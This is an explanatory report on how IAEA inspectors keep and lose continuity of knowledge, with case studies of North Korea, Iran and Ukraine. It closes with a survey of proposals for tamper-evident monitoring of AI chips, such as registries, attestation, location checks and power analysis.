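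Workers openly dismantled the equipment, covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while around a hundred North Korean officials and staff watched. According to the IAEA, the inspectors took home all the cut metal seals and the recordings from the 15 cameras. The inspectors also saw the first steps towards a restart, and by 26 December they had reported that North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002).

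After the inspectors left, the IAEA could not say where the spent fuel was. It said it would have to reinstall its equipment and measure the material again to restore continuity of knowledge. It would later need to do the same in Iran.

### Reprocessing, and a second round of monitoring

In April 2003 North Korea said it was reprocessing the spent fuel. Some American officials thought it was bluffing. When North Korea showed the pond to a visiting American delegation in January 2004, the rods were gone. North Korea announced its first nuclear test in October 2006.

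Inspectors returned in July 2007 after an agreement between North Korea and five other governments, and confirmed that the same five facilities had shut down. According to the IAEA's *Aplicación de salvaguardias en la República Popular Democrática de Corea* (2011), the new arrangement did not include accountancy or verification of nuclear material. Inspectors could see that the reprocessing plant was idle but had no mandate to establish what had become of the plutonium. In April 2009 North Korea again ended its cooperation. The inspectors removed their own seals, switched off the cameras and left the next day.

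They have not returned to verify anything since. In April 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi reported a rapid increase in the operation of the Yongbyon reactor and more activity at the reprocessing unit, and cited an estimate that North Korea has a few dozen warheads, according to Euronews (2026).

### Enrichment outside the monitored boundary

Enrichment offered North Korea a route to a weapon that needed neither the reactor nor the spent fuel. The seals at Yongbyon could therefore remain intact while North Korea developed a centrifuge programme outside the sealed facilities. North Korea did not answer the IAEA's questions about the programme in 2002. It revealed in November 2010 that it had been pursuing enrichment, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011).

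The failure to detect centrifuges was a weakness of the wider arrangement, not of the cameras and seals, which had not been installed to look for them. North Korea's safeguards agreement required it to declare any enrichment, but the IAEA had few ways to check whether the declaration was complete. Swipe samples might have picked up traces of enrichment if people or equipment had moved between the sites, but North Korea refused to allow them.

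### Detection without prevention

The monitoring worked as a means of detection. The IAEA knew about the broken seals at the pond the day they were broken, well within the three-month detection goal for spent fuel. With quarterly visits, it might not have found out for weeks.

Wolfsthal estimated that North Korea could open at most 8 to 10 cans a day, or perhaps a quarter as many if it could use only the equipment in good condition. Fuel containing a significant quantity of plutonium filled 107 to 128 cans, so removing it would take 11 to 16 days at the faster rate and 43 to 64 days at the slower one. Reprocessing would take longer still, so governments had time to respond before North Korea could have new plutonium from the rods.

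The seals and cameras did not stop North Korea from breaking the freeze in December 2002. The risk of early detection did not deter it, because it had decided to act openly, and the inspectors had no power to keep anyone away from the spent fuel pond. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003. Alvarez blamed the crisis largely on the American government's refusal to negotiate, while the administration said that it would not give in to nuclear blackmail.

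The freeze prevented substantial plutonium production before it collapsed. At 6 kg a year, the small reactor could have produced about 48 kg of plutonium in eight years, although it would probably have produced less, given its history of damaged fuel. The two larger reactors might have added far more. A former US defense secretary had expected them to be finished in 1995 and 1996, whereas Wolfsthal thought they were still several years from completion when work stopped. The agreement as a whole prevented this production, but the United States would have found it harder to keep supplying oil without evidence that the plants were shut.

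The case is weaker evidence that seals can reveal a secret diversion. North Korea cut the seals in front of witnesses, so the events of December 2002 did not test whether inspectors would have noticed a skilful forgery. American officials were also confident that their own intelligence could detect the start of reprocessing, so they might have discovered the restart even without the IAEA. But they could hardly have checked by satellite whether the cans in the pond were still full. Inspectors had been checking the seals there until the week North Korea cut them, so governments knew that it was only beginning to take the fuel.

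## Losing continuity of knowledge and trying to restore it

North Korea deliberately ended continuity of knowledge at Yongbyon in front of the inspectors. Most gaps have more ordinary causes, such as a dead battery or scaffolding blocking a camera, and inspectors often discover the gap before they know its cause. The cause largely determines what other evidence survives and who is willing to help fill the gap.

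### Causes of loss

| Cause | Example | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Device failure | A camera's disk fails between two visits | Seals, other cameras and the operator's records |
| Operator error | A crew breaks a seal while replacing a valve | Camera images and the crew's work log |
| Accident | A fire cuts the power and damages part of a store | Records kept elsewhere, and many of the containers |
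| War | Inspectors leave, and shelling cuts the data links | Whatever the equipment stored before it stopped |
| Withdrawn cooperation | The state removes cameras and stops reporting | Results the inspectorate already has |

Device failures and operator errors usually affect one device or one room, and the host usually wants to resolve them. A war can disable many devices at once, as in the earlier example of a shared power supply, and also keep inspectors away. When a state withdraws cooperation, the inspectorate loses both its equipment and the party that would normally explain what happened. Since 2025, both war and withdrawn cooperation have caused losses of continuity in Iran.

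### Why a short gap can be harmless or serious

Suppose a crew with a crane and a heavy transporter needs at least six hours to take a 100-tonne cask out of its store. If the camera fails for two hours and the cask is still in place afterwards with its seal intact, nobody can have removed it during that time.

Uranium hexafluoride in a small cylinder is much easier to take. At 60 per cent enrichment, a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) corresponds to about 42 kg of uranium. As solid hexafluoride, this weighs roughly 62 kg and fills about 12 litres. Two people could load a few small cylinders holding that amount into a van within minutes, so a gap of half an hour may be enough to remove it.

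Centrifuge parts are even harder to track. A rotor is the thin-walled tube that spins inside a centrifuge, and bellows are flexible sections that join the parts of some rotors. One person can carry them, and new ones give off no radiation that a door detector could pick up. More importantly, a workshop can keep making them. If it produces ten rotors a day, a three-day gap in monitoring could mean 30 rotors that are not on any list, and counting the ones in the store would not reveal them.

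### Recovery, step by step

Imagine an enrichment plant whose store holds 30 sealed cylinders. A power failure stops the camera for 36 hours, and the plant keeps running on another supply. Inspectors could proceed as follows:

1. **Assess the gap.** They use the last good image and the state-of-health data to establish when the evidence stopped and resumed. They then list what somebody could have done in that time.
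2. **Obtain records.** They ask for movement logs, gate records and accounting reports, and compare them with data already in Vienna.
3. **Check seals and identities.** They find that 27 seals are genuine and intact, while three have broken.
4. **Count.** All 30 cylinders are there, though somebody could have exchanged any of the three with broken seals.
5. **Measure.** They weigh those three, measure the enrichment through the walls and take samples.
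6. **Reconstruct production.** They calculate how much enriched uranium the plant could have made during the gap.
7. **Bound what remains unknown.** They work out the largest diversion that would still be consistent with all the evidence.

The early steps take little effort and show where the more demanding ones are needed. If all 30 seals had been intact, the containers sound and the plant idle, the inspectors could have stopped after the third step.

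For the sixth step, inspectors can use the fact that enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. It splits the feed into an enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails:

product = feed × (feed enrichment − tails enrichment) ÷ (product enrichment − tails enrichment)

If a plant fed in 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5 per cent and produced 60 per cent material with tails at 2 per cent, it made 1,000 × 0.03 ÷ 0.58 = 51.7 kg. If the tails were really at 1.5 per cent, it made 59.8 kg. The difference of about 8 kg contains 4.9 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore need to measure the tails as well as the product, and to check that the operator has declared all the feed.

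### Present inventory and past history

A complete count and measurement can recover the present inventory. They cannot recover the history, meaning what happened to the items during the gap.

For stored uranium, the current inventory usually matters more than the history. If every cylinder is there and holds the right amount at the right enrichment, none of the declared stock is missing, even if somebody moved a cylinder and brought it back. History matters more for production equipment, because a workshop or enrichment plant that ran unobserved may have made something that is now elsewhere.

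Suppose inspectors counted 2,000 rotors at their last visit to a workshop and return five years later. The state shows them 5,000 rotors, with records of 4,500 made and 1,500 broken:

2,000 + 4,500 − 1,500 = 5,000

The numbers match, but they would also match if the state had made another 1,000 rotors, hidden them and left them out of the records. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies in purchases of raw material, wear on the machines and staff rosters. They can also calculate an upper limit on production. If the machines could make eight rotors a day for 250 days a year, they could have made 10,000 in five years, 5,500 more than the records show. That limit is too high to rule out a large hidden stock, and it covers only the known workshop.

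### Iran's first loss, 2021 to 2022

Iran accepted unusually extensive monitoring under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and the European Union. Besides nuclear material, the IAEA monitored centrifuge manufacture, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and serves as a moderator in some reactors. Ore concentrate is what uranium mills produce, before conversion and enrichment.

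The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. It also stopped applying its additional protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate as a result, and will not be able to restore it.

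Inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but they have no continuous record of how many it has made since 2021. Reinstalling the cameras would start a new record but would not fill this gap.

Inspectors still had access to the declared enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, so this first loss did not extend to the enriched uranium. By the time of the attacks in June 2025, the IAEA's knowledge of different parts of the programme was of very different ages:

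| Part of the programme | Last verification before the attacks |
|---|---|
| Manufacture of centrifuges and their components | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Uranium stocks | 17 May 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant at Natanz | 11 June 2025 |

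### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to establish a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The attacks, which the United States joined on 22 June, lasted until 24 June and affected seven facilities known to have contained nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab.

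The IAEA stopped its fieldwork when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In its September report, the IAEA said it had also lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's current inventories of nuclear material. It described this loss as urgent, but did not call it irreversible.

Iran may also have moved some of the uranium. In a letter of 13 June, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. Protecting material from bombs is a legitimate aim, but if Iran moved cylinders without declaring it, inspectors could no longer rely on their last known locations.

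### How much uranium is at stake

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 834.4 kg was in other chemical forms and 9,040.5 kg was hexafluoride:

| Enrichment of the hexafluoride | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The estimate combines Iran's declarations, inspectors' work up to the day before the attacks, and calculations based on the plants' earlier operation. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA director general's June report, states that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of the most highly enriched uranium. The other 8 kg was therefore an estimate even before the bombing.

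These weights refer to uranium, without the fluorine. Taking all 440.9 kg as exactly 60 per cent enriched gives

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

Because the material is enriched "up to" 60 per cent, the true figure may be slightly lower. The verified part accounts for 10.4 significant quantities and the unverified 8 kg for about 0.2, so the amount of material of concern would hardly change even if all 8 kg were a calculation error.

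A significant quantity is a planning value, so 10.6 of them do not mean that Iran could build exactly ten weapons. Grossi has nevertheless publicly used a similar figure, warning that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, though he added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

### Partial access, then another war

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025. On 9 September, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections and notifications at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Grossi had earlier proposed that Iran submit updated design information for the affected plants and a special report on its enriched uranium. The second step of recovery would have used these records, but Iran never supplied them.

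Inspectors regained much of their access to undamaged sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records ten inspections or design checks in October and November 2025, at Bushehr and at a site in Tehran. By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into 12 of the 13 unaffected facilities at least once. The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Iran refused access to all the bombed facilities and to the new Isfahan plant.

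The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November 2025 the board adopted a resolution that, according to the IAEA (2025), demanded precise accounting information and full access "without delay". The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the resolution illegal and unjustified, and Iran ended the agreement the same day.

The IAEA monitored the bombed sites using commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so the agency asked to verify the inventory inside. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked and that it could not be expected to implement safeguards normally.

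On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA halted its verification work a second time. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 m from the Bushehr reactor. The agency had not inspected the bombed plants since the first war, so it could not separate the effects of the two wars.

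After that, inspectors visited only Bushehr, from 1 to 3 June and from 12 to 15 September. Between those visits they had no access to any facility. They had visited other undamaged sites before the second war, although Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025. The IAEA had reported that no reprocessing was under way at two Tehran facilities as of late December 2025. In June 2026 it could no longer confirm this, so part of the knowledge inspectors had recovered was already out of date.

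### The board turns to the Security Council

The board had postponed reporting its non-compliance finding to the UN Security Council, although the IAEA's statute requires such a report. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, presents the repeated delays as chances for Iran to change course.

In June 2026 the board adopted another resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. It notes that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that it was unable to verify. This result is inconclusive in the sense used earlier, because the IAEA has not found that Iran diverted the uranium but cannot rule out that it did.

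On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. This was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action by the council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Grossi told the council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access and urged it to do so immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

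In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still lacked information about the uranium and access to verify it. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel network. Grossi said in March that the agency believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in the same network.

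By then, 17 months had passed since the first attack, while the detection goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that at the board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling".

### Iran's case and the replies to it

Iran argues first that the attacks caused the problem. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as denying any non-compliance and blaming the alleged failures on American and Israeli aggression. The attacks explain much of the loss of access since June 2025, but not the board's original finding, which came a day before the first attack and concerned undeclared material and activities that the IAEA had been asking about since 2019.

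Iran also argues that normal safeguards are "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continue. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that discussions on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities, but reaffirmed that it would resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

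The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the agency holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it or make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), another statement by the four powers, cites the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevents access. Iran's ambassador said that safe access was "materially impossible".

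Iran's security argument is stronger for visits than for written reports, since nobody has to enter a damaged tunnel to submit an inventory. But an attacker could use an inventory that lists locations to choose targets. Iran has raised this confidentiality concern, citing an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The IAEA's proposed "technical and gradual measures" might help resolve it. For example, Iran could first report quantities and container numbers, then disclose each location only when inspectors were ready to go there. The initial report would still be an unverified declaration, but inspectors would have something to check, and Iran would find it harder to change its account later to fit what they found.

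### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia

War interrupted safeguards in Ukraine too, but the IAEA recovered much more there. Russian forces seized the Chornobyl site on 24 February 2022, and on 8 March the agency reported that it had stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems. The troops left at the end of March, and an IAEA team reached the site in late April. By the summer the systems were sending data to Vienna again.

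At Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces captured in March 2022, the two-week interruption of the data link ended without inspectors visiting. An IAEA mission reached the plant on 1 September, and the agency then stationed staff there. In its reports on Ukraine that year, the IAEA said it had found no indication that would raise a proliferation concern.

| | Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia | Iran's bombed facilities |
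|---|---|---|
| Main material | Spent fuel and reactor fuel | Enriched uranium hexafluoride |
| Host state | Ukraine wanted the monitoring restored | Iran has refused access and reports |
| Physical damage to the monitored stock | Apparently little | Unknown |
| Inspectors' return | Within months | Not by November 2026 |

It helped that much of Ukraine's nuclear material was in heavy, intensely radioactive fuel assemblies, which are difficult to remove and relatively easy to count. A broken data link is also less serious than a stopped camera, because inspectors can collect the stored images later and establish what happened to the material as well as how much is there.

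Ukraine is responsible for the safeguards declarations for Zaporizhzhia, but Russian forces control the site. Neither Chornobyl after March 2022 nor Iran has this problem. An honest declaration from Kyiv could be wrong because Ukrainian officials could not see what was happening inside, which makes direct access for inspectors especially valuable.

### What a later inspection in Iran could establish

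If inspectors found the cylinders with genuine, intact seals on sound containers, they could carry forward the old measurements for most of the 432.9 kg without much new work. They would still have to measure the other 8 kg.

If Iran had moved the cylinders or broken the seals, inspectors would need to weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and take samples. Finding close to 440.9 kg would restore a verified inventory. They would still not know where the cylinders had been since June 2025, but that would matter much less once the uranium was back under seal. They would also want to compare the uranium's detailed isotopic composition with earlier samples, in case somebody had replaced part of the stock with material from an undeclared plant.

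Damaged cylinders would be the hardest case. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a solid uranium compound on nearby surfaces. Suppose inspectors found 380 kg in intact cylinders and estimated that the rubble contained 45 kg, with a standard uncertainty of 15 kg. The amount missing would be

440.9 − 380 − 45 = 15.9 kg of uranium

At three standard deviations, the uncertainty is 45 kg in either direction, so the result would be consistent with no diversion but also with a loss of 61 kg, or 1.5 significant quantities. Inspectors could narrow the range by taking more samples. If the uranium lay under a collapsed tunnel that nobody could safely excavate, they would instead have to state how much they could not account for and secure the tunnel so that nobody could remove the uranium.

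At the enrichment plants, inspectors could count the surviving centrifuges and examine the wreckage. Before the attacks, the three plants had 125 full-sized cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, with more than 20,000 machines. A careful survey might account for many of them, but it could not show how many spare machines Iran had made since February 2021.

Inspectors have no earlier result to restore for the new Isfahan plant. They could verify its design and take swipe samples, which might reveal whether anyone had enriched uranium there. Clean samples would be reassuring, but they might also be clean if the plant had been used only to store closed cylinders.

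The uncertainty about centrifuges makes any missing uranium more worrying. Going from 60 to 90 per cent enrichment takes only about 1 per cent of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent from natural uranium, so a small undeclared plant could do it. If inspectors recovered all 440.9 kg, Iran would have to start with less enriched material and need far more centrifuges or time. If even 42 kg were missing, inspectors could not rule out that Iran had enough hidden centrifuges to process it.

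## Tamper-evident monitoring of AI hardware: what the nuclear precedent supports

Some researchers and legislators want to monitor the chips behind advanced AI with inventories, seals, cameras and signed data, much as the IAEA monitors uranium. AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations at once, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). A server often holds eight chips, a rack holds several servers, and a large data centre has thousands of racks joined by fast cables. Developers use the chips to train AI models (adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well) and then to run the finished models for users (inference).

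The United States already has a reason to monitor chips, because it restricts exports of the most advanced ones and wants to know whether buyers smuggle them to China. States might also agree one day to limit or test the most powerful AI models, and would then want to check each other's compliance. Depending on the rule, a verifier may need to know how many chips a party has, where they are, whether they are idle and what they compute. Nuclear inspectors have long experience verifying counts, locations and shutdowns, but much less with anything like checking what a chip computes.

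### From an arms control study to engineering

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early detailed comparison, reviews verification under non-proliferation, arms limitation and test ban treaties. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had missed undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be comparable to those arms control had managed if engineers first developed secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and if states set up a limited system that they could later expand.

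The strongest systems have a good record, but it is less reassuring because a state can stop applying them. For non-proliferation, the strongest system requires an additional protocol, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

More recent work is about engineering. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the technical measures to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

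*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include tamper-proof cameras. The proposals focus more on hardware that is already under control than on finding hardware that is not, a weakness they share with early nuclear safeguards.

### Counting and identifying chips

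Chip production is far more concentrated than uranium mining. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspectorate could therefore count new chips as they leave a few factories.

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

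*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. Inspectors could check the chips in a data centre against the registry, but labels are easy to copy. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and examining the labels for tampering.

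A stronger method is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity and software. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has built this into Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its customers. Each day, the service compares signed measurements with the values expected from untampered equipment. Attestation works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the older Hopper generation.

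Fleet Intelligence is also an NVIDIA service that operators can choose whether to install, and NVIDIA judges the measurements. This is reasonable for a customer looking for faulty equipment, but an international inspectorate would need to check the signatures itself and confirm that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could forge them.

Small manufacturing differences could also identify a chip, as random scratches inside the IAEA's metal seal identify the seal. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes measuring these differences before sale and having the chip repeat the measurement later. As with the seal, this requires a reference record, so it could not show whether a chip first measured in 2027 was the one that left the factory in 2024.

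### Checking where a chip is

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a trusted server in Singapore receives a signed reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A reply after 60 milliseconds allows any distance up to 9,000 km. The chip may be in China or near the server on a slow connection, so this result is inconclusive. A verifier can narrow the range by assuming normal internet speeds, but the result is then less certain because some private connections are faster.

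Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must lie within all of their circles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to reject false locations. Of the 169 measuring points that responded in its test, one reported a physically impossible response time, apparently because its registered location was wrong. The verifier therefore has to check the locations of its measuring points as well as those of the chips.

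Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a response-time system would cost less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have built a rudimentary prototype for NVIDIA's H100 chip, and NVIDIA is working on its own version. The method does not cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips can respond only when they are installed and connected.

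BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and ask owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which nobody could do with a cask of spent fuel. If smugglers had diverted 5 per cent of a large stock, 59 random requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Embassy staff would need to recognise replicas and copied serial numbers. Owners could use chips from a reserve stock while theirs were away.

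*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald suggest video inspections as a cheaper supplement and cite the IAEA's surveillance cameras and laser curtain as models. They point out that IAEA-grade cameras are not commercially available and that software could replace live footage with a synthetic scene.

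### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031.

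*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a revised text offered for the annual defence bill, would accept audits at the buyer's site, attestations by a reliable company, response-time checks or other methods. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require reports of tampering. It does not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

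By mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip security bills that senators were considering for the defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to publish the final text in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, cites the H100 prototypes as evidence that the technology works. A prototype shows that the basic method is feasible, but not how often it would fail across millions of chips or how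 well it would resist a determined smuggler at that scale.

Rehman (2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) objects that the committee's version of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, so an owner who had moved chips might know when to return them. Rehman has no legal experience, but the objection is consistent with nuclear practice, which includes unannounced inspections. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations.

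### Idle, or computing what?

Inspectors could fairly easily verify that a data centre is idle. Koopmanschap and Barten use a conversion of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-class chips. Inspectors could disconnect the electricity supply to a hall, seal the switches and install a meter, and the operator would then have to restore power to run any large computation. As with the frozen reactor at Yongbyon, inspectors would not need to know what the chips had done before the shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt.

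While the chips are running, inspectors need to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the two leave no distinguishing physical traces. An inspector can measure uranium months after enrichment and tell that it was enriched, but a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model as after answering harmless questions. Either devices have to collect evidence during the computation, or the operator has to keep records that inspectors can check later.

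Power measurements are one possible source of evidence. Training repeats similar steps across many chips, which makes the power rise and fall in a regular rhythm, whereas inference follows users' irregular requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) turns this difference into a statistical test. It starts with

facility power = constant overhead + power of the AI workload

and looks for a peak at the frequency of the training steps. The study assumes 20 measurements a second, enough to pick up rhythms of up to 10 cycles a second. Its workloads are mathematical models, not recordings from a data centre, and its model of inference has no regular rhythm by design. The building's own electrical equipment may also smooth out the signal the test depends on.

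Measurements on real hardware have begun on a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 during training, inference and other work, including training hidden within declared inference. A sensor at the chip can detect changes in current that are smoothed out in the building's supply, but a large data centre would need thousands of sensors, each protected against tampering.

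Network monitoring could reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records hashes of everything entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Optical splitters would copy the light in the cables to the device. The verifier could later check selected traffic against the operator's account of what the chips did. The study estimates that 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens (word fragments) a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, or 3.5 million gigabytes a day. Storing only one 32-byte hash for every 1,000 tokens would take about 550 gigabytes a day. The components exist, but the complete device is still a concept.

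Customers can also use signed records to check a calculation after it has run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay another company to adapt or run a model. It divides the calculation into blocks, saves the intermediate results and gives the customer their hashes. The customer can later have selected blocks recalculated in a protected part of a processor. If the customer checks 50 of 1,000 blocks at random, the chance of discovering falsification is more than 99 per cent if the company falsified 100 blocks, but 5 per cent if it falsified only one.

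Recalculation can confirm that the declared work produced the declared result, but not that the data centre did nothing else, just as a correct account of 40 casks does not rule out a forty-first. To check for undeclared work, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the total capacity of the chips, using measurements of power or network traffic.

### Sealed housings and hardware guarantees

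Like the IAEA's cameras, all this equipment would need protection from the operator. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the components that engineers still have to design. The enclosures have to cover every surface while letting out a great deal of heat and admitting power and data cables.

Hardware-enabled guarantees combine such a housing with a guarantee processor, which enforces rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a design in which this processor sits beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. It could, for example, keep logs or count the operations that many chips perform together. The paper lists a tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as future projects, so the design is still a research plan.

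The IAEA seals at Yongbyon could only reveal a violation. A guarantee processor could in principle prevent one, by blocking a forbidden computation or by ceasing to work if somebody opened its housing. The nuclear record therefore offers little evidence about how reliable these preventive functions would be, and is more relevant to logging and tamper indication.

The measures differ widely in how far developers have taken them:

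| Measure | Claim it helps to test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Number and location | In use for export controls |
| Central chip registry | Number, owner and declared location | Proposed |
| Cryptographic attestation | Identity and untampered software | Available for newer NVIDIA chips |
| Response-time check | Approximate location | Prototype |
| Power and current analysis | Idle or running, and type of work | Simulations and measurements on a single chip |
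| Hashes of network traffic | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Concept using existing components |
| Recalculation of signed records | Whether declared work is genuine | Research system |
| Sealed guarantee processor | Compliance with a programmed rule | Design |

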